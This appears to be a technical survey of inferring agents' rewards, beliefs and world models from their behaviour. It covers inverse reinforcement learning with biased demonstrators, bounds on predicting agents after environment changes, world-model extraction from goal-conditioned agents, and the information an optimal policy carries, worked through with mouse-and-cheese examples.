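| Same planner in all tasks, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner in all tasks, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Same planner in all tasks, nothing else | 2.6% |

The version that relied only on the shared planner inferred rewards that worked well with its own planner but were almost useless to any other. It was still generally the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do on grids with rearranged walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started close to optimal. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that the inferred reward is right.

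Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. The version with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, far more than an observer of real people could expect. The neural network also planned inexactly. For the optimal demonstrator without noise, an exact planner led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards led to 86.9%. But the exact planner assumed the right model of that demonstrator, and its result fell to 8.7% when they added noise to the demonstrator's behaviour.

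If the observer knows the agent's bias, the bias can help the observer infer the reward. In a grid experiment in *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational demonstrator always made a detour to the larger of two rewards, while a short-sighted one went to the smaller reward whenever it was worth anything, so only the short-sighted demonstrator's behaviour revealed whether the smaller reward was zero.

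### High rewards and high hopes

An agent can plan perfectly and still act on false beliefs. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing it a month before the deadline, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student knew how long the paper would take might conclude the student wanted to miss the deadline.

An agent's choices between two options can leave the observer unsure whether it wants something badly or is too optimistic about getting it. Suppose a mouse chooses by a softmax rule with temperature 1. It can take a crumb worth 1 or open a box that has a true 0.2 chance of holding cheese and is worth 0 if empty. The mouse opens the box 73.1% of the time, which implies that it values the box at 2. That value is the worth of the cheese multiplied by the chance the mouse expects of finding it, and the observer can infer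 only the product.

| | Accurate mouse | Optimistic mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of cheese | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of cheese | 10 | 2.5 |
| Value of the box by the mouse's estimate | 2 | 2 |
| Value of the box at the true chance | 2 | 0.5 |

Someone who knows the true chance and wants to help should open the box for the accurate mouse but give the optimistic one the crumb. Watching the mouse make the same choice again won't reveal which mouse it is, but watching a choice in which it can't be wrong about the odds would help. If the cheese were in plain view next to other food worth 5, the accurate mouse would nearly always take the cheese and the optimistic one would usually take the other food.

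The problem is just as bad for longer plans. A soft-optimal agent with false beliefs plans with its believed transition probabilities, P̂, instead of the true ones. The formula that Cao and colleagues proved for the rewards that fit its policy then becomes

R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

For any beliefs P̂ and any values v, this gives a reward that explains the behaviour, so the observer can't rule out any beliefs from the policy. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer has 80 equations for 2,000 unknowns, 100 for the reward and 1,900 for the beliefs.

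### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treated the reward, the believed dynamics and the true dynamics as three separate unknowns. Their method looks for the values that make the whole record of states and actions most probable, by maximising the sum over all observed steps of

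ln π(a | s) + ln P(s′ | s, a)

The policy π depends on the reward and the agent's beliefs, and P is the true dynamics. If the beliefs have no connection to the truth, the observed transitions give evidence only about the true dynamics, and the actions give evidence only about the reward and the beliefs together, so the observer still cannot tell the accurate mouse from the optimistic one.

In their experiment, Herman and colleagues assumed that the agent's beliefs were correct, which links the two terms. The observer can then use the agent's choices to learn about transitions that never appear in the record. If an agent always walks around a forest, moving through the forest may be unreliable. Their simulated agent crossed a map based on a satellite image, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. Joint estimation gave more accurate dynamics than using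 the observed transitions alone, and needed fewer demonstrations to predict the agent's behaviour well. The reward had only two unknown weights, one for the brightness of the ground and one for the goal, which limited how much of the behaviour it could explain. Since the agent had no false beliefs, the experiment didn't test whether the method could find them.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a prior on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Their method chooses the reward and beliefs that maximise the sum over all observed steps of

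ln π(a | s) + κ ln P̂(s′ | s, a)

The second term favours beliefs that agree with the recorded transitions, and the observer sets its weight κ. Suppose the mouse opened 10 boxes and 2 held cheese. The accurate belief makes this record 4,096 times as probable as the optimistic belief does. If κ is 1, the observer favours the accurate belief by 4,096 to 1, provided that both values of cheese seemed equally plausible beforehand. If κ is 0.1, the odds are only 2.3 to 1, and if κ is 0 they are even. The mouse's choices don't affect these odds, because both explanations predict the same choices. κ expresses how well informed the observer thinks the agent is, and the observer needs some other reason for choosing its value.

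Wei and colleagues tested three values of κ on a grid of 25 squares where the agent walked from one corner to the opposite one. With κ at 0.001, the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves towards the goal, and the inferred reward was high even in squares far from the goal. With κ at 0.5 or 10, the imagined moves became rarer and the high rewards lay closer to the goal. They also applied the method to simulated walking robots, where it often did better than earlier methods, but those tests measured how well the robots moved, not whether the inferred beliefs were true. Wei and colleagues leave finding suitable priors for biased human demonstrators to future work.

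### Predicting an agent whose world model is unknown

An observer may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing exactly what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that the observer can see this utility. The only unknown is the agent's world model, which they represent as a structural causal model, a set of rules by which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer knows these results too.

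In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The treatments don't affect blood pressure, which is healthy in 40% of patients. The table gives shares of all patients.

| Blood pressure | Recover with A | Do not recover with A | Recover with B | Do not recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Unhealthy | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

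In total, 60% of patients recover with B and 40% with A, so the system chooses B. Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nothing changes for the 40% whose blood pressure was already healthy. The observer doesn't know what the system expects for the other 60%, because nobody has seen how they respond to treatment when their blood pressure is healthy. The system may therefore expect anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients to recover with B, and 20% to 80% with A.

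Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree with all the data. In the first, the recovery rates under the drug are 80% for B and 20% for A, so a system with this model would still choose B. In the second, the rates are 40% for B and 80% for A, so a system with this model would switch to A.

To state the bound in general, let z be the value that the new environment imposes on a variable, such as healthy blood pressure, and let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The observer subtracts the highest possible success rate of decision d* from the lowest possible success rate of decision d. When the agent has no other information about the case, its model must make d better than d* by at least

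P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d*(z, Y = 0) − 1

The first term is the probability of both z and success under d in the old environment, and the second is the probability of both z and failure under d*. If the total is above zero, the observer can be sure the agent won't choose d*. If the total is zero or less for every alternative d, some world model that fits the data makes d* at least as good as every alternative. In the example, the total is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for B over A, and 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for A over B, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

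Neither of the first two terms can be larger than the probability of z. So if the decision doesn't affect that probability, the observer can rule something out only if z was already true in more than half of all cases. If only 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure, no pattern of recoveries would have let the observer rule anything out. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure, that 80% of all patients had it and recovered with B, and that 50% of all patients had it and didn't recover with A. The system would then have to expect B to do better by at least 0.3.

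Data from more environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose the new environment changes both blood pressure and diet. If 40% of patients already have healthy blood pressure, 50% already follow the new diet, and the two are independent, only 20% match the new environment in both respects. If the agent is also grounded in a hospital where everyone takes the drug, half of that hospital's patients match, and the observer can use their results instead. In general, the observer can take the best lower limit for one decision from one environment and the best upper limit for the other decision from another.

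The observer also needs to know what will change. If both the agent and the observer know that something will alter blood pressure but not how, the lower bound is always −1 and the observer can't rule out any decision. Knowing how common each blood pressure will be afterwards helps. If 90% of the new patients will have healthy blood pressure for some unknown reason, the system can't expect B to be worse than A by more than about 0.56 among those patients.

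Assumptions about causes can help the observer more. If no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients who take the drug should respond like those whose blood pressure was healthy anyway. All of those patients recover with B and half recover with A, so the observer could predict that the system will choose B. But both of the world models above contain such a hidden factor, and a system with the second model would choose A. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also tighten under a weaker assumption, that the hidden link disappears once one accounts for another variable.

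Even in the old environment, the observer can't determine all of the agent's beliefs. Every patient with healthy blood pressure recovers with B, so choosing B over A can't harm them. Of the other patients, a third recover with A and a third with B, and these could be the same patients or entirely different ones. The agent may therefore believe that choosing B over A harms anywhere from none to 20% of all patients. Its behaviour reveals even less about its beliefs about fairness. However it behaves, it may believe that a patient's expected result would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group.

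The bounds become weaker if the agent's model is only roughly right. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the model's probabilities to be wrong by up to 0.1, the bound for B over A fell from −0.4 to about −0.55. An agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the gap in utility must exceed the smallest difference it responds to.

The agent may also pursue something other than the utility the observer measures. Suppose the system has its own measure of health, under which at least 90% of recovered patients count as successes. The bound for B over A is then −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, the bound falls to −1, and any decision remains possible.

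## 2024 to 2026: recovering the environment from an agent that can pursue many goals

Bellot and colleagues' observer watched an agent in one environment and often couldn't predict what it would do after the environment changed. But an observer who knows the agent's goal and sees it act well after many different changes can infer from its choices how the environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved this for agents that make a single decision.

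The environment is a set of variables that influence one another, and the agent may see some of them before it decides. The observer knows the agent's utility function and sees its policy after each of many changes to the environment, such as fixing one variable at a certain value. Some of these changes happen only with a certain probability.

Suppose a piece of cheese is in the yellow box with an unknown probability P and in the blue box otherwise. An experimenter then moves it to the blue box with probability q. The mouse adapts perfectly to each value of q, so it opens the yellow box as long as (1 − q)P is above 0.5. If it switches to blue when q reaches 0.375, then 0.625P = 0.5, so P is 0.8.

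The same method can reveal causes. Suppose a lamp that the mouse can't see is usually on when the cheese is in the yellow box. The lamp might affect where the cheese goes, or the cheese might trigger the lamp. If the experimenter forces the lamp on and the mouse's switching point moves, the lamp affects where the cheese goes.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies after all such changes determine the causal structure and the probabilities of every variable that affects utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the estimated probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these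 changes.

The proof requires that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it does not apply to mazes or any other task where an action affects the next state.

### Goals made of steps

In 2025, Richens and colleagues removed this restriction by keeping the environment fixed and varying the goal. They wanted to settle a dispute about whether intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it does not, because the world is its own best model and an agent can respond directly to what it perceives.

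Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, for anything from learned simulators to systems that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees the current state and never chooses at random. It takes a goal as input, and the simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called subgoals, and the number of subgoals is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either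 by completing a repair step by step or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

Two numbers describe how capable the agent is: the maximum goal depth N and the failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to N, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80%, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Nothing else about the agent matters, including its design and training.

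### Finding the point where the agent switches

Suppose each yellow box holds cheese with probability 0.3, and a trainer can give a mouse any goal. The trainer gives it a goal with two ways to succeed. The mouse can press the left lever, then open ten yellow boxes and find cheese in at most k of them, or it can press the right lever, then open ten yellow boxes and find cheese in more than k of them.

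The mouse has no deadline and can always get back to the boxes, so a competent mouse is certain to open ten of them, whatever the rest of the environment is like. The only decision that matters is which lever to press.

| k | Chance that at most k hold cheese | Chance that more than k do | Better lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
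| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

An observer who doesn't know the probability but sees the mouse switch levers at k = 3 can infer that the median number of boxes with cheese is 3, so the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. A mouse that ignored k and always pressed the left lever would have a 2.8% chance of success at k = 0, where the other lever would give it 97.2%. The shut valve that counted as a good regulator for Conant and Ashby would fail this test.

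The same test works for any transition. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let X be the number of times this happens in T attempts. An optimal agent switches at the median of X, which is within 1 of TP, so with 50 attempts the observer can estimate P to within 0.02.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If it switches at k, it preferred "at most k" at that point and "more than k − 1" just before. Since its failure rate is at most δ, both choices must have been reasonably good:

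P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

So k can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. By a standard inequality, the chance that X exceeds its mean by at least t standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the mean. Combined with the conditions above, this gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(TP(1 − P)), so k is within √(TP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of TP. Dividing by T gives the error in the estimate k/T. Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for taking the action and one for its result, and the lever adds another, so N = 2T + 1. Richens and colleagues' main theorem follows:

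|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P̂ is the estimate. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001. This general bound is loose for an optimal agent, whose switching point is much closer to TP.

Even a poor agent reveals a lot if it can pursue long enough goals. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs only ten times as many attempts as an optimal one to give the same bound. In the example with ten boxes, a mouse with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch only at 2, 3 or 4.

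The probabilities of rare transitions are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent can therefore be competent at such goals without knowing much about rare transitions.

An observer needs up to 12,000 questions to recover a whole environment with 20 states and 5 actions, if the agent gets 50 attempts per goal. The environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, counting those that follow from the others, and a binary search for each switching point takes up to six questions. Each answer is a choice between two levers and gives at most 1 bit. If the agent has only one reward, as in the work of Harwood and colleagues, its whole policy gives at most 46.4 bits. An observer needs several goals to recover an environment, much as Amin and Singh needed several environments to recover a reward.

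### Goals that end after one step

Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns goals that the agent must achieve with its next step. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy doesn't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

In the proof's environment, all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

One-step choices can still show how actions compare, as when the mouse chooses a yellow box over a blue one. The observer learns more from the levers because the mouse can use them to bet for or against the same event. With a single attempt and k = 0, the mouse presses the right lever only if a yellow box holds cheese at least half the time. That goal has a depth of 3, so the observer can learn something about a single probability from a few steps.

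### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. Each agent learned from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers trained ten agents for each length and used a simpler version of the method, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

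| Steps of experience | Mean error with goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For each agent, they also estimated the greatest depth at which its average failure rate stayed within 4%. The mean error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of this depth, as the theorem's bound does. The theorem did not apply, because every agent failed some goals completely, so this suggests a low average failure rate may be enough.

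Longer questions helped little once the agent's own ignorance became the main source of error. An agent with 500 steps of experience had tried each action in each state only about five times, so it had little accurate knowledge for the observer to recover.

These agents planned with explicit models learned from experience. The extraction method used only their policies, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour. The experiment does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model also acquire one.

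### Information in a policy

The theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether or how the agent uses this information, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. For example, an agent could store the right lever for every goal in a table. An observer could work out the probabilities from the table, even though the agent never predicts anything.

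Researchers who can see inside a neural network may learn more by altering an internal signal that seems to represent part of the world and checking whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. The extraction method needs no such access, but it may underestimate what an agent knows. For example, an agent with an accurate model might plan badly and press the wrong levers.

The method can also return a false model. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts competently according to its own model instead of the true environment, the observer recovers that model with the same error bound. A mouse that wrongly believes 80% of yellow boxes hold cheese would switch levers at k = 8.

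Even the exact transition probabilities leave out some causal knowledge. If the lamp and the cheese's position change in the same step, the transition probabilities show that they go together but not which affects the other. A mouse can pursue new goals in the same environment without knowing this, but it would need to know it to cope with someone rewiring the lamp. Richens and Everitt's agents had to adapt to changes like that, so their behaviour reveals more about what causes what.

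### How much the goals test

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their environment. The proof also shows how little the goals require.

Suppose the mouse is in complete darkness and can't tell whether a box holds cheese. After pressing a lever, it can wander at random until it has opened ten yellow boxes. This may take a very long time, but the goal has no deadline, and the chance that at most k of the boxes hold cheese is the same as before. The mouse still only has to choose which lever to press, so a competent mouse must act as if it knew the probability of finding cheese.

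Cifuentes concludes that these goals depend on the environment only through the one probability they test. Besides that probability, the agent needs only enough arithmetic to tell which of two events is more likely. It doesn't have to navigate, and it can achieve a goal without knowing it has. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

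A robot could be very useful without ever having to bet on how often something will happen in 50 attempts. Such a robot might fail tests that require these bets, and then the theorem would not apply to it. This weakens the claim that any general agent must contain a world model. Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets would probably work as well.

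Cifuentes found a set of goals that is easier to describe. "At most 3 of ten boxes hold cheese" allows 176 different sequences of full and empty boxes, and the number grows exponentially with the number of attempts. Each new goal allows only two sequences, such as cheese in one box or several empty boxes in a row. If the probability of cheese is 0.3, the mouse should bet on three empty boxes over one with cheese, because 0.7³ is 0.343. But it should prefer one box with cheese to four empty boxes, because 0.7⁴ is only 0.24. These two choices put the probability between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the goals with ten boxes gave.

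Cifuentes proves that, for agents that don't choose at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error with such goals shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the depth, apart from a logarithmic factor. These bets are less artificial than the original ones, but they still have no deadline and test only one probability at a time.

### Agents that choose at random

An agent can also avoid committing itself by choosing at random. If a mouse presses each lever half the time, it always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, because the two chances add up to 1. Its failure rate is therefore at most 0.5, but its choices reveal nothing about the boxes.

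Cifuentes proves that this is the limit for such tests. An agent with a failure rate below 0.5 must favour the better lever whenever the difference is large enough, and the observer looks for the value of k where the agent's preference changes. The error again shrinks with the square root of the depth, but the bound is weaker. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.4, the bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.09 for an agent that never chooses at random.

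Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows random choices and requires competence only on average. The agent's expected failure rate must be low for a randomly chosen transition and value of k. This helps explain why the extraction could work on agents that failed some goals completely.

The proof separates easy questions from hard ones. If one lever succeeds at least 75% of the time, pressing the other gives up at least two-thirds of the best possible chance. An agent with an average failure rate of 1% can therefore make such mistakes on at most 1.5% of all questions. The hard questions, where the levers are nearly equal, all have k close to TP, so they make up a small share of the total when there are many attempts. With 2,500 attempts, the average error is at most about 0.05, plus a small term proportional to 1/T.

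More attempts can't reduce this bound to zero, because an agent that fails 1% of the time on average might always fail the same 1% of questions. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, longer goals do eliminate the error, because the limit on failure applies to each goal.

### Goals about what the agent can see

Cifuentes' mouse in the dark had to know the true transition probabilities because its goals referred to states it couldn't see. Cifuentes points out that if an agent's goals referred only to what it observes, and every state looked the same, its policy would reveal nothing about the transitions.

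Nayebi studies goals of this second kind. The agent bets on what it will observe after a fixed sequence of actions. Its best bet shows only whether the event has a probability above one half, so an observer can't tell 0.6 from 0.9. Asking about many different events may not help. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, where the best bets are always the same although the probabilities differ.

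The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Amin and Singh's experimenter used gambles in a similar way to measure rewards. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a lottery with a 0.6 chance of winning, but not to one with a 0.7 chance, the event's probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent and 0.15 for one with an average failure rate of 1%.

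The observer recovers the agent's predictions of future observations, but not necessarily the hidden transitions that produce those observations. Different hidden environments can look the same to the agent, and it doesn't need to distinguish them.

These bets also require memory. Suppose a mouse gets a clue in the morning that puts the chance of cheese in a box at either 0.9 or 0.1, with both equally likely. If it has forgotten the clue by evening, its average failure rate is at least 44%, whichever way it bets. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with a low failure rate must remember any difference that would reverse a confident bet. Like Wentworth's theorem about regulators, this result covers only differences that matter for some choice the agent faces.

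### Agents that are good at only some goals

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects that no imperfect agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for goals of every length. Suppose an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on some task, and does no better at the task when it is part of a longer goal. If its goal is to do the task 22 times in a row, it achieves less than 10% of the best possible rate, since 0.9²² is about 0.098.

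Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds for any fixed goal depth. But an observer can't count on deeper goals to make up for a high failure rate, because the failure rate may rise with depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore consider each transition separately and require the agent to be competent only at goals that test it. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r successes in T attempts and exactly r + 1. The second is more likely when P is greater than (r + 1)/(T + 1), so an optimal agent's choices place P between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(T + 1). For failure rates below one half, they prove that

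|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/[2(T + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With 50 attempts, a P of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the new method's error bound is about 0.044, compared with 0.075 from Richens and colleagues' general bound. But the new bound never falls below 0.031, however many attempts the agent makes, while the older bound goes to zero. This is because the probabilities of exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes stay close even when T is large, so an agent can confuse the two with little loss in performance. For an optimal agent, the earlier method's error also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the new method's advantage is smaller than a comparison of the general bounds suggests.

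Lu and colleagues decide which transitions to trust by checking whether each transition's true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. This requires already knowing the true probability, for example from a simulator or recorded data, so the method can audit an agent's knowledge but can't discover an unknown environment. In their experiments, the transitions that passed had smaller errors than the others, but the check itself makes this likely.

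A navigation test is more informative. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper.

They also prove that an observer can't skip the check by assuming the agent is competent. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour would be good. A mouse that switches levers at k = 8 might be competent, if the boxes hold cheese 80% of the time, or mistaken, if they hold it 30% of the time. To tell which, the observer has to open some boxes or see how often the mouse succeeds.

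## 2026: how many bits one optimal policy carries about its environment

To recover a whole environment, an observer may have to give a goal-conditioned agent thousands of specially built goals. Harwood and colleagues consider those goals unnatural and ask how much an observer can learn from an agent with a single ordinary goal, which is to maximize its total reward over time.

Their observer knows the reward, which depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The observer knows nothing about the dynamics, and treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Then the observer learns which deterministic policy is optimal. If X is the environment and Π is the optimal policy, Harwood and colleagues prove that

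I(X; Π) = n log m

This is the most that a list of n choices among m actions can carry, so the policy can carry no other information. The figure is the same for every non-constant reward and every discount factor, and whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a total over a fixed number of steps or a long-run average. Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, this theorem measures information about the dynamics.

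### Why every policy is equally likely

The mutual information equals H(Π) − H(Π | X), so it reaches n log m exactly when all mⁿ policies are equally likely before the observer learns anything and the environment determines which policy is optimal.

The first condition follows from swapping action labels. Given any two policies, π₁ and π₂, we can build a new environment by swapping the transition probabilities of their chosen actions in each state where they differ. In the new environment, π₂ moves between states exactly as π₁ did in the old one. Since the reward depends only on the state, π₂ earns what π₁ earned. Every other policy also has a counterpart that earns the same in the new environment, so if π₁ was the best policy in the old environment, π₂ is the best in the new one.

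The swap therefore turns the set of environments where π₁ is best into the set where π₂ is best. It only exchanges pairs of numbers in a list, which doesn't change a set's volume, just as reflecting a shape doesn't change its area, so the two sets have equal volumes. The same argument works for any other pair of policies.

The second condition fails in some environments. For example, if all actions have the same effects, all policies tie. Harwood and colleagues show that the set of environments with such ties has zero volume. For a discounted reward, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the denominator is never zero. The difference between two policies' values is therefore a real analytic function, which is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, p − q is zero only on the diagonal of a square. A function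 with a kink, such as max(0, p − 0.5), isn't analytic and can be zero for half of all values of p without being zero everywhere.

The last step is to find one environment where the two policies differ in value. In some state, they choose different actions. Suppose π₁'s action there leads to the state with the highest reward, while every other action in that state, and every action elsewhere, leads to a random state. Then π₁ earns more than π₂, so the difference in their values is not zero everywhere. There are finitely many pairs of policies, so the ties for all pairs together also have zero volume.

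The argument changes little for the other two ways of adding up reward. Over a fixed number of steps, the value is a polynomial. The long-run average depends on the share of time the agent spends in each state, which is again a ratio of polynomials if every transition has nonzero probability. The environments this condition excludes also have zero volume.

The exception is an agent that acts only once and never starts in some of the states, because its choices in those states don't affect its reward. If it always starts in the same state, it reveals only log m bits.

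### Two rooms with two tunnels

The smallest case has two states and two actions. A mouse lives in two rooms, and each room has a left and a right tunnel. Each tunnel leads to room 2 with its own fixed probability and otherwise to room 1. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in room 2, which has cheese, and 0 for every step in room 1. The environment consists of four probabilities, one for each tunnel.

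Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the mouse's chosen tunnels in rooms 1 and 2 lead to room 2. Subtracting the Bellman equation for room 1 from the one for room 2 gives

V(2) − V(1) = 1 + γ(p₂ − p₁)[V(2) − V(1)]

and therefore

V(2) − V(1) = 1 / [1 − γ(p₂ − p₁)]

The denominator is always positive, so room 2 is worth more than room 1. The best tunnel in either room is the one more likely to lead to room 2, whatever the discount factor. The same tunnels are best for the long-run average. The mouse spends a share p₁/(1 + p₁ − p₂) of its time with the cheese, and this share rises with both probabilities.

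If the mouse goes left in room 1 and right in room 2, the observer learns that the left tunnel is more likely to lead to the cheese in room 1, and the right tunnel in room 2. Each of these two inequalities halves the volume of possible environments, so the policy gives 2 bits, which is n log m for n = 2 rooms and m = 2 tunnels per room.

The observer still knows little about any one tunnel. At first, a tunnel's probability of leading to the cheese could be anything from 0 to 1, with a mean of 1/2. The larger of two such probabilities has a mean of 2/3, so the mean rises to 2/3 for each tunnel the mouse chooses and falls to 1/3 for the others. The chance that a chosen tunnel leads to the cheese less than half the time falls from 50% to 25%, but its true probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

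The policy's 2 bits include about 0.28 bits about each of the four probabilities taken alone, or 1.1 bits in total. The other 0.9 bits are about how the two tunnels in each room compare, and an observer who looks at one tunnel at a time would miss them.

The same policy can be optimal in environments where the mouse spends very different amounts of time with the cheese. If the tunnels it chooses lead to room 2 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the mouse spends 75% of its time with the cheese. If those tunnels each lead there with a probability of 0.02, and the other two each with a probability of 0.01, the mouse makes the same choices but spends only 2% of its time with the cheese.

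### An observer who does not know where the cheese is

Harwood and colleagues assume that the observer knows the reward. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, drops that assumption. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in either room, whatever the tunnels are like, and the mouse again goes left in room 1 and right in room 2. There are two explanations:

| Where the cheese is | Likelier way to room 2 from room 1 | Likelier way to room 2 from room 2 |
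|---|---|---|
| Room 2 | Left tunnel | Right tunnel |
| Room 1 | Right tunnel | Left tunnel |

The four combinations for the tunnels were equally likely at first, and two remain, so the observer has gained 1 bit about the environment. The observer now knows that the likelier way to room 2 is on opposite sides in the two rooms, but each tunnel's probability, taken alone, is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The policy gives 0 bits about the cheese, because both rooms are still equally likely to hold it. If the observer then inspects the tunnels and learns which ones lead to room 2 more often, only one explanation remains, and the policy gives 1 bit about the cheese.

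The same accounting works for any number of states and actions. Let R be the unknown reward, and suppose that it is never constant and is independent of the dynamics. Harwood and colleagues' theorem applies to each possible reward separately, so all policies are equally likely whatever the reward is. An observer who knows nothing about the environment therefore learns nothing about the reward from the policy alone. The information in the policy divides into two parts:

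I(X; Π) + I(R; Π | X) = n log m

The first part is how much the policy reveals about the environment to an observer who doesn't know the reward. The second is how much the policy reveals about the reward to an observer who knows the environment. In the two-room example, each part is 1 bit.

The second part can't exceed the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, so a little doubt about the reward only slightly reduces what the policy reveals about the environment. Suppose there are 20 states and 5 actions, and the observer knows that exactly one state contains cheese but not which one. The observer's uncertainty about the reward is then log 20, or about 4.3 bits. The policy carries 46.4 bits in all, so it still gives at least 42.1 bits about the environment. An observer who thinks any reward is possible could lose far more information about the environment.

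### 46 bits and 1,900 probabilities

How much of the environment the policy reveals depends on the environment's size:

| States | Actions | Bits in the policy | Free transition probabilities | Probabilities per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 46.4 | 1,900 | 41 |
| 20 | 50 | 112.9 | 19,000 | 168 |
| 100 | 5 | 232.2 | 49,500 | 213 |

The gap between the information in the policy and the information needed to describe the environment widens as the environment grows, because the policy specifies one action per state, while the environment has a set of probabilities for every action in each state.

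With 20 states and 5 actions, learning the optimal policy leaves one part in 95 trillion of the volume of possible environments. The space of environments has 1,900 dimensions, so narrowing the range of every transition probability by 1.7% would shrink the volume by the same factor. Halving every range would take 1,900 bits. To get that many, an observer would need the optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards, even if no two policies revealed overlapping information.

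The information isn't spread evenly, however. Suppose the mouse looks only one step ahead and wants to reach one particular state out of the 20. Under the uniform prior, an action has a 5% chance of leading there on average. For the action the mouse chooses, the best of five, the average is about 11%. The choice gives no information about how the remaining probability is divided among the other 19 states, except that their total is slightly lower.

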